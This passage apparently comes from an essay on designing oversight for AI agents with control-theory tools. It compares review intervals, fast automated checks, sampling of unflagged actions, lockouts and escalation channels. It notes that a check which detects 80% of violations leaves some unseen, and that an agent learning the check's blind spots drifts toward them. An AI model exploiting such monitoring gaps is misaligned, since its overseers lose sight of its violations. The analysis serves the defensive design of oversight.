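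The arithmetic is short. If the check closes a fraction f of the gap between reviews, trying zⁿ as before gives

z² − 2(1 − f)z + (1 − f) = 0

The solutions have size √(1 − f). Frequent reviews make f small, so the swings shrink very little from one review to the next. If each review also relies on the previous review's measurement, the last term becomes 1 and the first swing repeats at the same size forever, regardless of the interval between reviews.

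A reviewer can still look at the agent every six minutes, as long as each change to the limit is small enough to keep the overall correction slow. Paganini and colleagues use the same separation in a second design for the internet. A fast loop keeps links from overloading, and a slower one moves each sender towards its preferred data rate. The designer has to know an upper bound on the round-trip time to make the slower loop slow enough.

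Errors in the fast check last until the review corrects them. Suppose the check detects 80% of violations and holds the detected rate at 4 an hour. The true rate is then 5 an hour, so three violations go undetected between reviews held every three hours. If the reviewer reads only the cases that the check flagged, they will never see the fifth that it missed, and the limit will stay wrong. The reviewer therefore needs independent evidence, such as a random sample of unflagged actions.

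False alarms restrict the agent unnecessarily, so the check's response should be easy to reverse. For example, it can suspend a payment but shouldn't delete the account. An agent that learns which violations the check misses is more dangerous than a false alarm, because strict enforcement pushes it towards those violations while the check's readings improve.

Some problems can't wait for the next scheduled review. Telukunta and colleagues recommend a channel, first described by the management theorist Stafford Beer, that sends severe warnings directly to someone with the authority to act. This shortens the delay for the worst cases, provided only a few warnings qualify.

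The table compares the remedies by the kind of problem they have to handle.

| Remedy | Reversible errors | Irreversible harm | Self-reinforcing problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain set by the delay | Good, but slow | No help before the first correction | Only if the gain exceeds the growth rate |
| Graded response | Good, but can leave a lasting error | Weak; use a cutoff that stays in force | Only if it is strong enough to outpace the growth |
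| Smith predictor | Good with a roughly correct model | Prevents only overshoot that the model includes | The basic form fails |
| At most W unreviewed actions | Good, but slows the agent | Limits harmful actions before review to W | Limits new cases, but not their growth |
| Approval before every action | Usually too slow | Best, if reviewers stay careful | Prevents new cases only |
| Lockout or pause | Good if it lasts long enough | A lockout limits the rate of harm; a pause may come too late | A pause works if it stops the growth itself |
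| Fast check inside a slow review | Good if the review corrects slowly | Good only if the check can block the action | Good if the check detects the problem early |
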